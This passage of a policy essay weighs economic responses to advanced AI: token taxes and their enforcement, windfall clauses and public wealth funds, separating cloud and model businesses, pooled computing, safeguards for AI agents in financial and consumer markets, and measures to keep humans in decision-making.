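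Suppose 20 million people in a country each pay $20 a month for AI. They spend $4.8 billion a year, and a 10 percent tax on that raises $480 million if nobody cancels. Now suppose AI also replaces 500,000 workers who each earned $50,000 a year and paid 30 percent of it in tax. The government loses $7.5 billion a year, nearly 16 times what the AI tax raises. The companies that replaced the workers pay no tax on their AI, because the tax exempts business purchases. The government can still tax what those companies sell to consumers, but an ordinary value-added tax already does this.

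A provider could avoid the tax by reporting too few tokens, by secretly answering with a cheaper model or by hiding the tokens a model uses for reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the counts from outside. If that failed, the tax office could charge a standard amount for each kind of model. A provider that answered 10 million requests, at an average of 1,000 tokens each, would then owe tax on 10 billion tokens, whatever it reported. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Researchers have not yet made the first two methods reliable, so for now only inspection, the most intrusive method, would work.

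The tax is a share of the bill, so a tax office could often use the invoice instead of counting tokens. Since 2015, EU countries have charged value-added tax on digital services based on where the consumer lives. Counting tokens matters mainly when people pay a flat fee or when a company bundles AI with something else.

Token use is harder to tax when companies run models on their own servers. Say a tutoring company buys $10 million of tokens a year, and a 10 percent tax raises its cost to $11 million. If it can run an open-weight model on its own servers for $10.5 million, it will switch to save $500,000, and the government will collect no tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such users, but this would also let governments monitor a great deal of lawful computing.

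Irwin and colleagues see a possible American or Chinese veto as another obstacle to a token tax, which is still a research proposal. As a precedent, Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues argue that a coalition the size of the EU would be harder to threaten. A token tax suits countries without AI companies better than most of the other proposals do, but small countries could probably keep it only as part of such a coalition.

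### Sharing profits and ownership

A windfall clause is a promise that a company makes before it is rich. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that AI companies bind themselves to give away part of any profits that are enormous by historical standards. In their example, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of it, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of the rest. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $2.4 trillion in a year would owe about $251 billion:

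0.01 × $1.08 trillion + 0.20 × $1.2 trillion = $250.8 billion

Signing a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, costs an AI company almost nothing today because no company has ever earned close to 1 percent of world output. But a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to escape the promise. OpenAI's history supports this doubt. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company. Defenders of the clause can argue that a contract with outside beneficiaries would be harder to change than a company's own structure. No leading AI company has publicly signed one. If one did, the money could reach every country, but it would be a gift and would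 give governments no control over the company.

A public wealth fund would hold shares for citizens. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) suggests that large American companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value into such a fund each year, in shares, alongside a tax on privately held land. After ten years the fund would own about a fifth of each company, and every adult would receive a payment. Existing owners would bear the cost, and companies might move abroad to avoid it. A country could discourage that by taxing companies that sell there as well as those with headquarters there.

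Governments elsewhere can also buy shares, as Norway's fund does in thousands of foreign companies. Anthropic is now listed on the stock market, so they can buy its shares too. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year for their owners, a fund with 1.5 percent of the shares would be entitled to $15 billion. That is a lot for Norway's 5.6 million people, but countries without savings can't make the investment. Small shareholders also have little influence over what a company does.

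Direct payments give citizens a reason to defend the fund, but a government can still cut the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

### Competition law

A company that rents out computing and also sells AI models has a reason to hurt its customers. Suppose an AI company earns $200 million a year from its users and pays a cloud provider $100 million, of which $20 million is profit for the provider. If the provider stops serving the AI company, and 30 percent of the AI company's revenue moves to the provider's model at a 50 percent profit margin, the provider gains $30 million in profit and loses $20 million. If the provider had no model, it would lose the $20 million and gain nothing.

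The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that governments should separate such businesses or make cloud providers serve everyone on fair terms. They draw on the regulation of railways and other networks. In 1906 the US Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that they could not deny transport to rival producers.

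Separation could raise costs and reduce funding for AI firms. Google designs its chips, data centres and models together, which can make all three cheaper, and cloud companies have paid for much of the growth of independent AI firms. Supporters of separation reply that investors can supply money without controlling the computing hardware. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the money they received from Microsoft, Amazon and Google on their investors' cloud services. Some of the investors also gained rights to be consulted or to share revenue.

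Access duties keep the businesses together but need constant supervision, because a provider can obey them and still give a rival slower machines. The EU has gone further than the United States in imposing such duties. Its Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to apply the act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will bar cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers. This would help a government that wants to leave an American provider, if another provider has enough spare chips.

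American courts have been cautious about breaking up technology companies. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. No major government yet requires cloud and model businesses to separate. Only the United States could easily enforce such a rule against American companies. The EU can make access to its market depend on how these companies behave, but a small country that tried the same might lose the service.

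### Pooling computing and purchases

Mid-sized states could jointly fund AI facilities that none of them can afford alone. A 100-megawatt AI data centre costs about $5 to 6 billion, so ten governments each paying that much could build a gigawatt of capacity. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. It estimated the cost at roughly €30 to 35 billion over the first three years.

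Sharing also reduces idle capacity. If three countries each need 14 servers for public services at their busiest time of day and 3 at other times, they must buy 42 in total when they buy separately. If their busy hours never overlap, they need only 20 together (14 + 3 + 3). But if an emergency makes all three busy at once, they will be 22 servers short, and the country that hosts the machines may serve itself first. The members would therefore have to agree on shares beforehand. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, allocates much of the access to its machines based on what each participant paid.

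Joint purchasing could begin sooner. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean since the late 1970s, which gets small buyers lower prices. Governments could negotiate jointly for AI and ask for notice before a provider cuts off service, a copy of the model's weights held by a neutral party, or the right to run the model on their own servers. A provider might refuse to hand over its most valuable property, but it would have more reason to agree for an older model, which would still keep hospitals and tax offices running.

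Critics doubt that a laboratory shared by many governments could move fast enough. Airbus, which European states created to compete with American aircraft makers, took more than thirty years to deliver more planes than Boeing. The laboratory would not have that long if AI improved as quickly as AI developers expect. It could avoid much of the race by adapting open-weight models, but it would then depend on whoever publishes them.

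In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five large AI data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Governments elsewhere mostly have national projects. Pooling resources protects member countries' control better than licences issued in Washington would, but members would still need American chips and, in some cases, American permission to import them.

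### Rules for AI agents in markets

Financial regulators already apply several rules that would suit AI agents. Since 2018 EU law has required trading firms to mark algorithm-generated orders, record which algorithm generated each one and be able to cancel all of an algorithm's orders at once. American brokers must block customer orders that exceed set limits before they reach the exchange. Such controls need to act quickly, since a software error in 2012 cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

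AI agents that do ordinary shopping for consumers need similar rules. In September 2025 Google published a payment protocol in which the user signs a digital instruction stating what the agent may buy and for how much. A shop can check the signature, which makes it easier to settle who pays for a mistake. Such systems cost little per purchase, but identification lets companies learn more about what people buy, and the firms that issue the credentials could themselves become hubs of economic control.

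Spending limits on AI agents protect their owners much better than they protect banks. If 10 million agents each move a permitted $5,000 out of the same bank, it loses $50 billion, more than customers took from Silicon Valley Bank on its worst day. Supervisors would also need to limit the total that agents can move. If the agents had to spread their transfers randomly over 24 hours, the bank would lose about $2 billion in the first hour, and its central bank would have time to lend to it. The delay would annoy customers who needed their money, so a regulator would probably exempt small payments.

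Human approval works for rare, large decisions. A person who spends one minute on each trade can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose agents make 100,000 trades a day would need more than 200 reviewers, most of whom would soon approve everything. Trading halts work however fast agents trade, although an agent that expects a halt may sell before it begins.

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, make a more ambitious proposal in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They classify markets in which AI agents trade with each other by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily money and goods pass between them and the human economy. They think the world is drifting towards a market that nobody designed, with few barriers around it. They propose instead a deliberately separated market with its own currency, identities for agents and controlled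 points of exchange, so that a crash inside it would do less damage to the human economy.

The separate currency could also make trading fairer. If agents bid in dollars for scarce computing time, a user with ten times the money can bid ten times as much. If every user's agent instead starts with 100 credits, a user can outbid others only by having fewer credits left for other things. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that richer users may still have more capable agents, which would get more out of the same credits.

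A government that controlled the points of exchange would in effect be imposing capital controls, and could expect people to evade them as they do other capital controls. Agents that can hold stablecoins could settle in dollars outside the official market. A separate market would also make agents less useful, since people want them to buy real groceries and plane tickets. The proposal is most useful for agents that trade computing time, data or services with each other. Their owners might accept a closed market in return for clear rules. It remains a research idea, and the consumer agents now on sale buy from ordinary shops.

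Any country with its own exchange or banks can impose trading halts, order marking and limits on transfers, so these rules protect more governments than most other proposals do. A separated market would protect whoever ran its currency and identity system, which for a small state might be a foreign company.

### Keeping people necessary

Officials can gradually hand their decisions to AI even with taxes and trading rules in place. Kulveit and colleagues, who described this danger, suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking how much income goes to human labour and how many important decisions AI systems make. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue progressively to support people's incomes and their participation in important work. Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic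 procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent individual citizens' interests.

Keeping human skills is expensive. If the tax office that replaced 10,000 inspectors kept 2,000 of them working to preserve their skills, at $80,000 a year each, it would spend $160 million a year on work AI could do. Kulveit and colleagues accept that competition between countries makes such rules hard to maintain without international agreement. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. No government has adopted their measures as a programme.

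Some of the measures would still work if only one country adopted them. A state can require human judges in its courts, tax appeals and benefits decisions without losing business to foreign courts. AI delegates look weaker, because citizens would depend on the companies that supplied the delegates to represent them. Governments everywhere could adopt these measures, which is not true of licensing. But the measures are mainly meant to keep citizens in control of the state, so a government that wants to be free of that control has little reason to pass them.

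### A few supervised companies or many free ones

A regulator that puts 40 evaluators in each of five companies needs 200 people. It could not do this for thousands of companies, let alone for everyone who downloads an open-weight model. Strict licensing keeps the number of developers small, which makes supervision easier but also makes each developer more powerful. A government that relies on five companies can hardly threaten to close one. Publishing a model's weights spreads that power, because any state with enough servers can then run the model without permission. However, no one can enforce a waiting period on a published model or take it back from criminals.

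Competition law and pace limits also conflict. Rival companies that agree to hold back better products risk breaking the laws against cartels in the United States and the EU. Congress could solve this by letting a regulator set the limits. Access duties must leave a cloud provider free to refuse a customer who is building a weapon, but each exception gives the provider an excuse to refuse a competitor. A token tax would also work against supervision by giving companies a reason to leave the large providers for models that no one monitors.

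Regulators could compromise by licensing the newest models and allowing companies to publish the weights only after a delay. If the delay were one year and China also enforced it, countries outside the United States and China that rely on open-weight models would be at least a year behind, and they would have to rent anything better from the licensed companies. Their governments have little reason to agree to this unless they get a place among the evaluators or a guarantee of continued service. But the bills in Congress would leave decisions about release to American officials.
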